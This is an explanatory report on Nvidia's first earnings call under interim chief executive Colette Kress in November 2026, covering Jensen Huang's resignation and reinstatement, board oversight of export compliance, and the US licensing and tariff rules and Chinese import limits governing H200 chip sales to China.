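# Colette Kress's first earnings call as Nvidia's interim chief executive, and the halt to H200 shipments to China

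## Background: Nvidia, its chips and how an earnings call works

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress led her first earnings call as interim chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant supplier of chips for artificial intelligence. She was to run the company until its board appointed a permanent chief executive. Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and had led it for 33 years, had resigned five days earlier after disclosures about his personal conduct. Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China. The Hopper family of chips includes the H200, which the US government had cleared for sale to approved Chinese customers. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Kress did not explain why the shipments had stopped or say whether the halt would be permanent.

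### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia made its name with graphics processors for video games. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor handles fewer, more varied ones. That design suits graphics because the chip can compute many pixels at the same time. It also suits modern AI models because most of their computing consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, which can easily be split across thousands of small processing units.

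Developers need such chips both to train a model and to run it. In training, they adjust the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, using a large body of data. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. Training a leading model can occupy many thousands of data center chips for weeks or months, and serving it to millions of people takes many more. Governments care who gets these chips mainly because a company that cannot buy enough good ones has to train smaller models or wait longer for results.

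Nvidia now earns far more from this business than from the older one. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, puts the Data Center division at about 93% of sales, leaving roughly $8.2 billion for everything else. The summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives a finer split. "Hyperscale" customers, the operators of the largest data centers, accounted for $60.1 billion. A group labelled AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise brought in $47.5 billion, and Edge Computing made up the remaining $8.2 billion. These categories sort customers by type, not country, so they don't show sales to China.

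Much of what Nvidia now sells to data centers is complete systems rather than individual chips. A rack combines processors with memory and networking, so cloud operators, Blackwood notes, have to consider power, cooling and network bandwidth as well as GPU speed. The industry analyst Kerravala (2026) argues in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Nvidia's advantage over its rivals lies in the systems, software and supply chain it has built around its chips, and never lay in the chips themselves.

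### Where the H200 stands

Nvidia groups its data center chips into generations and names each after a scientist. The three relevant to this report are, from oldest to newest, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia also sells its GPUs paired with general-purpose processors of its own design. "Grace Blackwell" is a Blackwell GPU with a Grace processor, and "Vera Rubin" is a Rubin GPU with a Vera processor.

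The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, two generations behind its newest, Vera Rubin. Nvidia described Vera Rubin as "now in full production" in August 2026 and reported that the rack-sized version, the NVL72, had shipped by 17 November. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, which carries the full text of Nvidia's results release, lists racks already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure and Nebius. According to Kerravala, the largest customers needed about a month to bring Vera Rubin into production, half the time Grace Blackwell had taken. Nvidia plans an upgraded Vera Rubin Ultra for 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, for 2028.

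The H200 is still a capable chip. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* says the Hopper line was designed to speed up the training of AI models, and AsiaOne calls the H200 a powerful processor for training and running advanced ones. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures it for Nvidia in Taiwan. Buyers with free access to Vera Rubin would have little reason to build a new data center around the H200, but buyers in China lacked that access, so for them it is more useful to compare the H200 with the other chips available there.

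Kress disclosed the halt using Nvidia's phrase "licensed Hopper data center products", which is slightly broader than "H200". It covers any Hopper product that Nvidia sold to China under an export licence, meaning US government permission to sell a controlled product to a named foreign customer.

### How an earnings call works

Companies listed on a US stock exchange report their finances every three months, and most follow the written report with a conference call for investors. Nvidia routinely publishes its results before the call. For November 2026, it scheduled the results for about 1:20 p.m. Pacific time and the call for 2 p.m., which gave analysts about forty minutes to read them. In its notice for the equivalent call a year earlier, Nvidia (2025) also promised written commentary in advance from Kress, who was chief financial officer.

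On an earnings call, executives read out prepared remarks and then take questions. Anyone may listen to the webcast, but under the terms of the 2025 notice only financial analysts and institutional investors may ask questions, so reporters cannot follow up. The transcript *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call* shows the usual opening, in which an operator mutes the lines and explains how to join the queue. Toshiya Hari of Nvidia's investor relations staff then introduces the speakers, Huang and Kress. *Colette Kress on first Nvidia earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Hinchliffe, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 the board's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke first and then handed over to Kress.

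Prepared remarks and answers deserve slightly different readings. A company drafts its remarks in advance, and its lawyers can review every word, so the wording is probably deliberate. In the question session that follows, analysts choose the topics, some of which can be unwelcome. Executives rehearse for the likely questions, but their wording is looser. Hinchliffe notes that Kress had to field questions about keeping staff and about a Congress under Democratic control, topics that quarterly accounts would not cover. Leaving a topic out of prepared remarks is also a weaker signal than declining to answer a direct question about it.

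Guidance, or the outlook, is a company's published forecast for a coming period. For the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3%, or between $126.1 billion and $133.9 billion. It also publishes forecasts for profit margins and operating expenses. Companies sometimes forecast further ahead. Nvidia had forecast revenue growth of 70% for the fiscal year ending in January 2028, and Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, describes what would happen to that forecast as one of investors' central questions going into the call.

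Companies often state the important assumptions behind their forecasts. On the call, Kress said Nvidia had assumed no Data Center compute revenue from China in its fourth-quarter outlook. On its own, this shows how Nvidia calculated the forecast and little more. A company may leave out a customer because sales to that customer have ended, or only because it cannot predict them and would rather beat its forecast than miss it. Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping H200s to China, which was a statement about the present and either true or false that day.

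Executives have good reason to be careful with their words in either half of the call, because investors trade on them within minutes and misleading statements can break the law. Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% in late trading on 17 November, after a week of falls. Listed companies submit their results to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, on Form 8-K. In the form for its November 2025 results, Nvidia (2025) specified that the press release and the finance chief's commentary were "furnished" and not "filed". This puts both documents outside Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which lets investors sue over misleading statements in filed documents they relied on. Both are still subject to the general ban on securities fraud, which also covers what executives say aloud.

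The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives a company a defence if a forecast turns out wrong, provided the company labelled it as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings. Statements of present fact and explanations of past events have no equivalent protection, so an executive with a sensitive fact to disclose has an incentive to state it briefly and say no more. Because terse disclosure is normal on these calls, the lack of a stated reason for the halt is at most weak evidence that Nvidia was hiding a particular reason.

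### Whose quarter was it?

Nvidia's fiscal year runs about eleven months ahead of the calendar, so fiscal 2027 ends in January 2027. Nvidia (2026) reported in August that its second quarter had closed on 26 July, so the third ran for thirteen weeks, from 27 July to 25 October 2026.

Huang resigned on 12 November, eighteen days after that quarter had closed. Every sale in the results Kress presented took place while Huang was chief executive, including the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products sold to China. Kress contributed to the quarter's results as finance chief but did not run the company. Kerravala similarly argues, more generally, that Nvidia's results cannot show whether the company copes without its founder, and that only the guidance is relevant to that question.

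The guidance was the first that Nvidia issued with Kress in charge, but it was not purely hers. The fourth quarter began on 26 October, so Huang was still chief executive for its first two and a half weeks. The chips that Nvidia expects to deliver in the quarter also depend on a product line and supply agreements that took years to put in place. Five days is too short to rebuild a forecast of this size from nothing, but long enough to change one line of it, such as the assumption about China. The dates alone don't establish whether anyone did.

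The fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 has fourteen weeks instead of thirteen, so the forecast is not directly comparable with the results. Forecast revenue of $130.0 billion is about 12% higher than the reported $115.8 billion, but revenue per week would rise only about 4%, from roughly $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion.

### Colette Kress

Kress joined Nvidia as chief financial officer in September 2013, after nearly 25 years in finance roles at technology companies. According to *What we know about Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim CEO* (Scribner, 2026), Kress started at Texas Instruments, then spent 13 years at Microsoft, including four as finance chief of its Server and Tools division, and nearly three years at Cisco. Nvidia's annual revenue grew about fiftyfold, from about $4.28 billion before Kress arrived to nearly $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026.

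Investors already knew Kress well. *Why Nvidia turned to 'strategic' CFO Colette Kress* (Hinchliffe, 2026) describes her as a key face on Wall Street for a company where Huang reportedly had as many as 60 direct reports. She lacked a background in engineering, and Scribner notes that this raised questions about who would steer Nvidia's technology. Kress kept the finance post when she became interim chief executive, so on 17 November she answered for the accounts and, for the first time, for the company's decisions.

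### From the first reports to the call

Most of the dates below come from Nvidia's announcements and from the articles by Scribner and Hinchliffe. The two entries on export policy and the board committee come from Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November | Axios reports that Huang has admitted an affair and that Nvidia's board will investigate | Scribner |
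| 9 November | Axios reports on Alice Huang, a former executive at the Nvidia customer Megaspeed International | Scribner |
| 10 November | The independent members of Nvidia's board issue a statement | Nvidia |
| 11 November | *The New York Times* reports that Huang had an affair with an employee who reported to him | Scribner |
| 11 November, evening | The board meets and picks Kress to take over on an interim basis | Hinchliffe |
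| 12 November | Nvidia announces Huang's resignation and Kress's appointment | Nvidia |
| 16 November | The US government issues new export rules | Technopolis News |
| 17 November | Nvidia unveils a board committee on national security policy, export controls and trade risk | Technopolis News |
| 17 November, hours before the call | Huang states that he would be "honored" to return | Hinchliffe |
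| 17 November, 2 p.m. Pacific time | The earnings call begins; Kress discloses the halt | AsiaOne |

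## Huang's resignation and the authority given to Kress

Kress was interim chief executive for twelve days, from 11 November, when Huang's resignation took effect, to 23 November, when Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate him. Her one earnings call in the post came about halfway through, when the board was still ruling out Huang's return. Her authority to make decisions that day depended on the terms the board had set by then.

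### From the first report to the resignation

Brian Mast, who chairs the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the committee first sought an interview with Huang on 5 November and would issue a subpoena if necessary. According to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026), which relies on the Associated Press, NBC News and *The Independent*, the first press report came two days later, on 7 November, when the *Financial Times* said Huang had had a relationship with a businesswoman. An unnamed source told NBC News that she was a Chinese spy.

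Huang confirmed part of this in an email to employees, which Nvidia published on 8 November as *A Message to Our Company*. He admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife and apologised, but did not name the woman. On the national security concerns, he wrote only that he would cooperate with an investigation and was committed to protecting Nvidia and the country.

The board opened that investigation the same day. In its statement, it cited reports that Huang had been "the target of a foreign intelligence effort" but did not claim that he had helped anyone. A committee of independent directors would oversee the investigation with outside lawyers. The board said it had confidence in Huang and no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets.

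On 10 November Nvidia announced in a one-sentence statement that the independent directors had chosen Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney for the Southern District of New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, as investigators. The directors did not repeat the board's expression of confidence, but the statement was so short that the omission may mean nothing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang*, pointed out that the board then had no chair and the company had no compliance chief.

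*The New York Times* reported on 11 November that Huang had also had a relationship with an Nvidia vice president who reported directly to him (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*). The board met that evening, and Huang resigned.

Huang left office on Wednesday 11 November, and investors learned of it the next morning. Press accounts give both dates for the resignation. Nvidia's announcement, dated 12 November, described it as "effective immediately". According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026), the company's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission says the board accepted the resignation on 11 November, with immediate effect. An automated summary of the same filing, secwatch.observer's *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO; CFO Colette Kress named interim CEO* (2026),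 also gives 11 November as the effective date and puts the time of filing at 8:52 a.m. Eastern on 12 November.

### Why Huang left

Nvidia initially gave no reason for Huang's resignation. EconoTimes noted that the company did not connect it to the investigation or to Huang's email, and the announcement thanked him for "immeasurable contributions". Nvidia first gave a reason five days later, when Harvey Jones, the new chair of the board, told investors on the earnings call that Huang had resigned following "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, standards, and cultural norms", as quoted by Hinchliffe. Jones did not specify the behaviour, and the quoted statement does not mention espionage or chip exports.

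The order of events suggests that the board accepted Huang's resignation because of his relationship with a subordinate. On 8 November the board already knew about the first relationship and the spying allegation, and it still backed him. Three days later it accepted his resignation, and the most important new public information was the second relationship, the one with the subordinate. Companies commonly restrict relationships between managers and the people who report to them, because managers influence their pay and promotion, so this reading fits Jones's mention of a code of conduct. It also fits Nvidia's later announcement that the board was taking Huang back, which said the directors were satisfied with his "candor". They would have had little reason to mention candour unless they had wondered whether he had told them everything.

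Still, this is an inference, and the board faced growing pressure from other sources in the same three days. House committee chairs had given Huang until 11 November to respond to a request for a closed-door briefing. Investors were selling. The chief executive of a systems integrator, which assembles and installs computing equipment for clients, told Martin anonymously that one cautious client did not want to invest while an investigation was open. The public record does not show how much weight the directors gave to each of these pressures.

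Whether Huang resigned or was forced out is partly a matter of wording. The Associated Press wrote that he "was forced out", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia creates 3-member export control panel as Jensen Huang exits* (2026). Nvidia has always called it a resignation, and Jones said on 17 November that the board had accepted it unanimously, as Barua (2026) reports in *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang's return, sets up oversight committee*. Both descriptions can be true, since the *Financial Times* had reported that the board was considering removing Huang, and an executive who expects to lose such a vote will often resign first.

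### Megaspeed and Alice Huang

The woman in the first reports was Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who is not related to Jensen Huang. She is a former executive of Megaspeed International, a cloud computing company in Singapore. There are two separate allegations, and the evidence for them differs.

One is that she was working for Chinese intelligence. According to an Associated Press account relayed by Inquisitr, *The New York Times* reported that anonymous US officials believed Chinese intelligence had recruited her to persuade Nvidia to increase China's access to its most advanced chips. China has denied trying to ensnare Huang. Nvidia has acknowledged the reports and is investigating them, but has not endorsed them.

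The other allegation is that Megaspeed diverted chips, which means taking delivery of controlled chips in a country where their sale is allowed and then sending them to a country where it is not. The Associated Press says Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. In December 2025 the company said there was "no evidence" of such exports. On the day Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, Megaspeed added that it had cooperated with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department, and had hired a US law firm to check its compliance.

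Only Singapore has announced the results of an investigation. Its authorities said on 12 November that they had questioned Alice Huang and confiscated her passport in 2025 while investigating Megaspeed. They found insufficient evidence that she had committed a crime. They also suspected her of giving inaccurate information, and barred her from returning to Singapore. These findings don't clear her or support the spying claim. They also don't establish whether chips reached China, since breaking US export rules isn't necessarily a crime in Singapore.

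As far as press coverage shows, US authorities had published no comparable finding about Megaspeed or Alice Huang by 23 November. President Donald Trump said on 9 November that the FBI was investigating. Two weeks later he said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang and did not consider his return a security risk, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Trump also said Nvidia should continue investigating its own compliance with export controls.

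Trump's statement deserves some weight because a president can see intelligence that the public can't. But it did not address Megaspeed, and Trump was not neutral, since he had publicly called for Huang's return the day before and took credit for it afterwards. His statement is also much less informative than a completed investigation would be. Christina Clark, a former federal prosecutor cited by EconoTimes, said Huang and Nvidia could face criminal liability if evidence tied Huang to efforts to facilitate export violations or prevent scrutiny of them. On that view, the affair matters legally only if it led to such efforts, and nobody has publicly shown that it did.

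The Megaspeed case concerns chips that allegedly reached China without US permission, whereas the US government had licensed the Hopper shipments that Kress said had stopped. Nvidia might well have become more cautious about lawful sales to China while under suspicion over unlawful ones, but the Megaspeed allegations would not have required it to end the licensed shipments.

### The post Kress took on

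Huang resigned as president, chief executive and board member. Kress took over only as chief executive, "until a permanent successor has been named", and kept her finance post. Nvidia did not name a new president or announce a board seat for her.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief each to certify its quarterly and annual reports. While Kress held both posts, she would have to give both certifications, which removed the check provided by a second person. Investors also had no second executive whose answers they could compare with hers.

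The board above Kress now had a chair, Jones, a position Nvidia had never had before. Its May 2026 proxy statement, which informs shareholders before the annual meeting, used the title of lead independent director (Nvidia, 2026). A lead independent director usually coordinates the board members who are not executives. A chair normally runs the board and sets its agenda, and Jones also began to speak for it publicly.

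EconoTimes' *Nvidia Names Colette Kress Interim CEO After Huang Resigns* (2026) notes that Jones had been on the board since 1993, the year Huang co-founded the company. He had earlier run Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips. In the announcement, he did not mention China but said he expected operations, customer commitments and the product roadmap "to continue without interruption". That sounds like an instruction to keep things steady, although companies say something similar in almost every announcement of this kind.

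### What could Kress decide alone?

Nvidia did not publish a list of decisions for which Kress needed the board's permission, so the limits of her authority have to be inferred from general rules. Nvidia is incorporated in Delaware, where a company's business is by law under the direction of its board, and officers have the powers that the bylaws and the board give them. A chief executive normally handles ordinary business without asking the board but needs its approval for the largest commitments. A merger generally needs a shareholder vote as well.

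An interim chief executive has the full powers of the office unless the board limits them. "Interim" describes only how long the person is expected to serve. Any limits are mostly practical. Someone who may leave in a few months has less reason to start a ten-year project, and directors who have just lost a chief executive are likely to want to hear about anything sensitive in advance.

Under these rules, Kress probably had the formal power to pause the China shipments. Licensed Hopper sales to China made up only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the third quarter, and a chief executive could ordinarily pause a product line of that size without a board vote. But few subjects were more sensitive for Nvidia that week, so it would be surprising if she had stopped the shipments without at least telling Jones. The directors could also have overruled her if they disagreed. If Nvidia did decide to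 stop the shipments, the board therefore at least tolerated the decision in practice.

### The committee on national security and export controls

The board also took a more direct role in this area through a new National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, which Nvidia announced on the morning of 17 November, hours before the call. It is a standing committee, unlike the one behind the Kim investigation, which has a single matter to examine.

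Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and the other members are Stephen C. Neal and John O. Dabiri. Nora Johnson had joined the board only in July 2026. According to the biography Nvidia published when she joined, she trained as a lawyer, chairs the audit committee at the drug company Pfizer, and sits on its regulatory and compliance committee. This gives her relevant experience of supervising compliance in a regulated business, though the biography lists no post in export control. Huang had warmly welcomed her appointment, so it was not a response to the scandal.

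The committee oversees Nvidia's national security policies, compliance with export controls and management of global trade risk. It must meet at least once a quarter, partly with management and partly without, and it will retain outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance. The change with the most immediate effect was that Nvidia's existing National Security Team and Global Trade Compliance Team would now report directly to the committee, and to Kress on day-to-day operations.

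If compliance staff report only to an executive, that executive can set a warning aside and the directors may never learn of it. A direct line to the board lets the staff take the warning to the directors themselves. Kress still managed the people who check exports day to day, but she could no longer control what the board heard from them.

Nvidia described the committee's role as oversight. The announcement did not give it the power to approve or block individual sales, and did not mention the H200 or any change to shipments. Although Nvidia disclosed the committee and the halt on the same day, the committee probably did not make the decision to stop shipments. It was new and its outside experts had not yet been hired, so it was poorly placed to make a considered decision about an entire product line. The full board could have made such a decision without it.

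Six days later Nvidia added that the committee consisted solely of independent directors and was hiring a law firm with national security experience. The company was also starting a search for a chief compliance officer, a new position that would report to a separate board committee responsible for nominations and corporate governance. This at least began to fill the gap that Stanciuc had pointed out on 10 November.

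### Kress's standing under Huang

Press accounts disagree about how much influence Kress had before she took over. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huang had "belittled" her in a meeting in the summer of 2026, calling her a "reporting CFO" who was not qualified to advise him on the toughest decisions. *The New York Times* reported that she had clashed with Huang's daughter Madison, who served as his de facto chief of staff, and with Madison's husband, Nico Caprez, who was increasingly important in Nvidia's dealmaking. Hinchliffe relays both reports and contrasts them with Kress's reputation as a strategic architect of the company's rise. On the call, Jones told investors that she had been "instrumental in executing strategy".

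Both descriptions could be true, since a finance chief can be essential to carrying out a strategy and have little say in choosing it. Jones also had an obvious reason to praise the person he had just put in charge, and accounts of one harsh meeting may reflect Huang's temper more than Kress's usual role. If the *Journal* is right, though, she may not have taken part in Huang's most important decisions before she took the job. It would then be a mistake to assume that policy on China before 12 November was hers as well as his, or that she felt bound to continue it.

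### The shares and the search for a successor

Nvidia's shares were down more than 10% before trading opened on 12 November, according to a Reuters report that EconoTimes cites. The Associated Press put the fall at the open at 14%, and NBC News at 12%. The shares recovered most of that loss by midday and closed down 4.3% at $166.19. Nvidia's market value dropped below $4 trillion during the day for the first time since 2025, and fell by about $515 billion over the week of reports about Huang.

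The closing figure is a poor measure of what investors thought Huang was worth, because many had probably sold before the announcement as the reports accumulated. The shares had also been below their October record before any of this, which EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) links to wider worries about the valuation of AI companies. Some of the concern was about China and had nothing to do with who replaced Huang. Before the resignation became public, JPMorgan analysts wrote that national security concerns had raised the risk of stricter limits on direct or indirect shipments to China.

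Inquisitr reported that the board began its search without a formal succession plan. The board said it would consider internal and external candidates but never publicly named any. Reuters reported that analysts had discussed Kress herself and Ian Buck, an engineer who joined Nvidia in 2004 and contributed to CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia did not confirm that Buck was under consideration. Trump wrote that only Tim Cook, who had left Apple in September, could replace Huang, and the analyst Dan Ives called Cook "a dark horse candidate".

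The search ended on 23 November, when Nvidia announced that Huang was returning as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. Jones would remain chair, and Kress would continue as finance chief. The board said it had received input from "senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. The shares were up roughly 34% by midday, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). That was far more than they had lost on 12 November, but investors were reacting both to Huang's return and to a signal that Washington would not treat him as a threat.

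The board rehired Huang before it had the results of its own investigation, which Nvidia said would "proceed to conclusion" with his cooperation. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors. In *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026), a governance expert told CBS News that rehiring Huang showed a "lack of courage". Ives thought the board had no choice. When the directors announced the decision, they addressed Huang's candour, his ability to lead and national security, but did not mention the code of conduct that Jones had cited six days earlier.

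Nvidia also did not explain who would now supervise the export compliance teams from day to day. It had given that role to Kress as interim chief executive on 17 November. If the role belongs to the office of chief executive, it passed to Huang, whose own conduct was still under investigation.

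## How H200 chips could be sold to China

The United States had to license the export of H200 chips, and China had to allow their import, before a Chinese company could install them in a mainland data center. Nvidia's compliance teams could prepare for the American decision but had little influence over the Chinese one. By November 2026, the United States had cleared about ten buyers, but China was admitting far fewer chips than those buyers wanted.

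### Washington's controls before 2026

The US government first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and later tightened the restrictions several times. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* summarises one later round, which extended licence requirements for chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes and made exporters notify the government about a few high-end gaming chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country.

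Nvidia could apply for a licence to sell the H200 to China, but officials reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", which meant they would normally refuse. Some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" exports, according to *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), an analysis by the US Congress's research staff at the Congressional Research Service.

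For a time Nvidia sold China a weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 Trump required a licence for that too, and Nvidia's chips temporarily left the Chinese market, according to *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) in the Chinese business magazine Caixin. In August he offered to license the H20 if Nvidia paid the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) treats this as the forerunner of the H200 arrangement, which used the same approach with a better chip and a higher rate.

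Trump announced on 8 December 2025 (*US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced*, 2026) that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take 25%. The announcement followed a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang.

### The licensing rule of January 2026

On 15 January, the Commerce Department put the licensing half of the arrangement into law with a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips exported from the United States to China and Macau, provided they fell below two technical limits.

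One limit is that a chip's total processing performance must be below 21,000. This is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H200 peaks at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance is about 15,800. The other limit is that the chip must exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's rate is 4,800.

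Meeting the limits only entitled Nvidia to have its application considered. It also had to certify, with evidence, that:

- the exports would not delay any order from US customers for its advanced chips, or use factory capacity abroad that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them;
- China and Macau would receive no more than half as much H200 computing power as US customers had received since the chip's launch;
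- the chips were not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and the buyer would screen anyone who used them remotely;
- a buyer renting out the chips would not pass on models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission;
- an independent laboratory in the United States would test every shipment before export.

The volume condition capped H200 shipments to China at half the number US customers had received, so if US customers had received a million, Nvidia could send at most 500,000 to China. This allowance would have grown slowly by 2026, because most large US customers were moving to newer chips. The supply condition was probably harder to meet for newly made H200s than for ones already in a warehouse, since only new production takes up factory capacity.

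Nvidia also had to give the US government a list of intended remote users based in, or with owners in, China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Remote access is a recurring concern in US policy because a company can train a model on chips it rents over the internet.

By May 2026 Washington had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports allowances of up to 100,000 chips per company. If all ten had received the maximum, they could have bought about a million H200s in total.

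### From Taiwan to China through the United States

The January rule offered case-by-case review only for exports "from the United States", and kept the presumption of denial for chips sent to China from anywhere else. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, a licensed chip in practice had to go to the United States before it could go to China.

If Nvidia has a licence to sell H200s to Tencent, it brings a batch of finished chips into the United States, where the importer pays a 25% tariff on their value. A laboratory then tests a sample from the batch to check that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. Nvidia can export the batch to Tencent once it has sent the laboratory's certificate to the Commerce Department.

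Trump imposed the tariff by proclamation on 14 January, and it took effect the next day, together with the licensing rule. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), defines two narrow bands of performance. It does not name the H200, but the chip falls into one of the bands. According to *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case, the bands appear to target the H200 and the MI325X, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.

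The tariff proclamation exempts chips for large US data centers, research, repairs, startups, consumer products, industry and the public sector. Almost anyone importing an H200 for use in the United States could claim an exemption, but an importer sending the chip on to China could not. White & Case concludes that the tariff is unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the country.

Importers can often get a refund of duty, called drawback, on goods they later export, but the proclamation allows no drawback on these chips. Importers can also sometimes avoid duty by exporting goods from a foreign trade zone, which customs law treats as outside the country's tariff territory. But the January rule requires the laboratory to test the chips inside "the customs territory of the United States". Together, the proclamation and the rule seem to leave no way to test the chips in a zone and export them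 duty-free.

If the customs value of the $2.4 billion of Hopper products that Nvidia sold to China in the third quarter equalled their sale price, the tariff would be:

$2.4 billion × 0.25 = $600 million

The $600 million figure illustrates how the tariff works, and the amount the Treasury actually received could be lower. Customs value is usually based on the price in the sale that brings the goods into the country, and Nvidia may have imported the chips from a supplier or subsidiary for less than its Chinese customers paid. At a customs value of $1.6 billion, for example, the tariff would be $400 million. Some of the chips may also have entered the United States and incurred the tariff in an earlier quarter.

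### Why the charge fell on the import

Trump had described the charge as a share of Nvidia's sales to China, so collecting it when the chips left for China would have been simpler, but there were two legal obstacles. The Constitution's Export Clause states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department issues export licences, says that "no fee may be charged in connection with" a licence application.

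A tariff on imports avoids both problems, at least in theory. Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court accepted in 1976 that this power includes charging fees. In February 2026 it struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under a different law, but said Section 232 does authorise duties.

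The arrangement worked as a tax because the testing requirement brought the chips into the United States, which they would otherwise have had no reason to enter. The Congressional Research Service cites press reporting that this is "widely accepted" as the purpose of the test. The test may also have some security value, since it checks that Nvidia is exporting the chip it described, but a laboratory in Taiwan could presumably have done the same check.

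It is uncertain whether the charge was legal. Dong argues that it was an unauthorised tax on exports, and the exemptions are good evidence for this. If nearly every chip that stays in the United States is exempt, the tariff falls on the rest because they are going to be exported. The Supreme Court does allow the government to charge exporters for services it provides, but a charge based on a chip's value does not look like a fee for a service. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the tariff might apply to some chips that stay, and would not apply to chips made in the United States and sold to China. It could therefore encourage domestic manufacturing, which is closer to what Section 232 is for. Courts have also traditionally given presidents some latitude under that law.

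A court might never settle the question. The companies that paid the tariff had the clearest grounds to sue, but if they won, the government could refuse the licences. Dong thinks companies and states could bring a case. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked for access to Nvidia's records and did not try to cancel the arrangement. The legal doubts evidently did not stop Nvidia from selling under it in the third quarter.

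### Beijing's limits on imports

China never published terms comparable to the January rule. Information about its restrictions comes mostly from anonymous sources, and the two ministries responsible did not respond to Reuters' questions in November. The reports are consistent about the direction of the policy.

In January 2026, just as Washington cleared the way for H200 sales to China, Chinese customs officials were reportedly told to block all H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump introduces 25% tariff on export of chips, including Nvidia H200*. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, later required companies to get its approval for each purchase. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

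Beijing eased its restrictions slightly in the summer. In July *The Information* reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. That month Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the US Commerce Department, said deliveries had begun but in very small numbers. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips.

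Chinese officials also wanted companies to keep most of their US-licensed chips off the mainland, and directed buyers to Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware noted that Hong Kong lacked the electricity to run so many chips.

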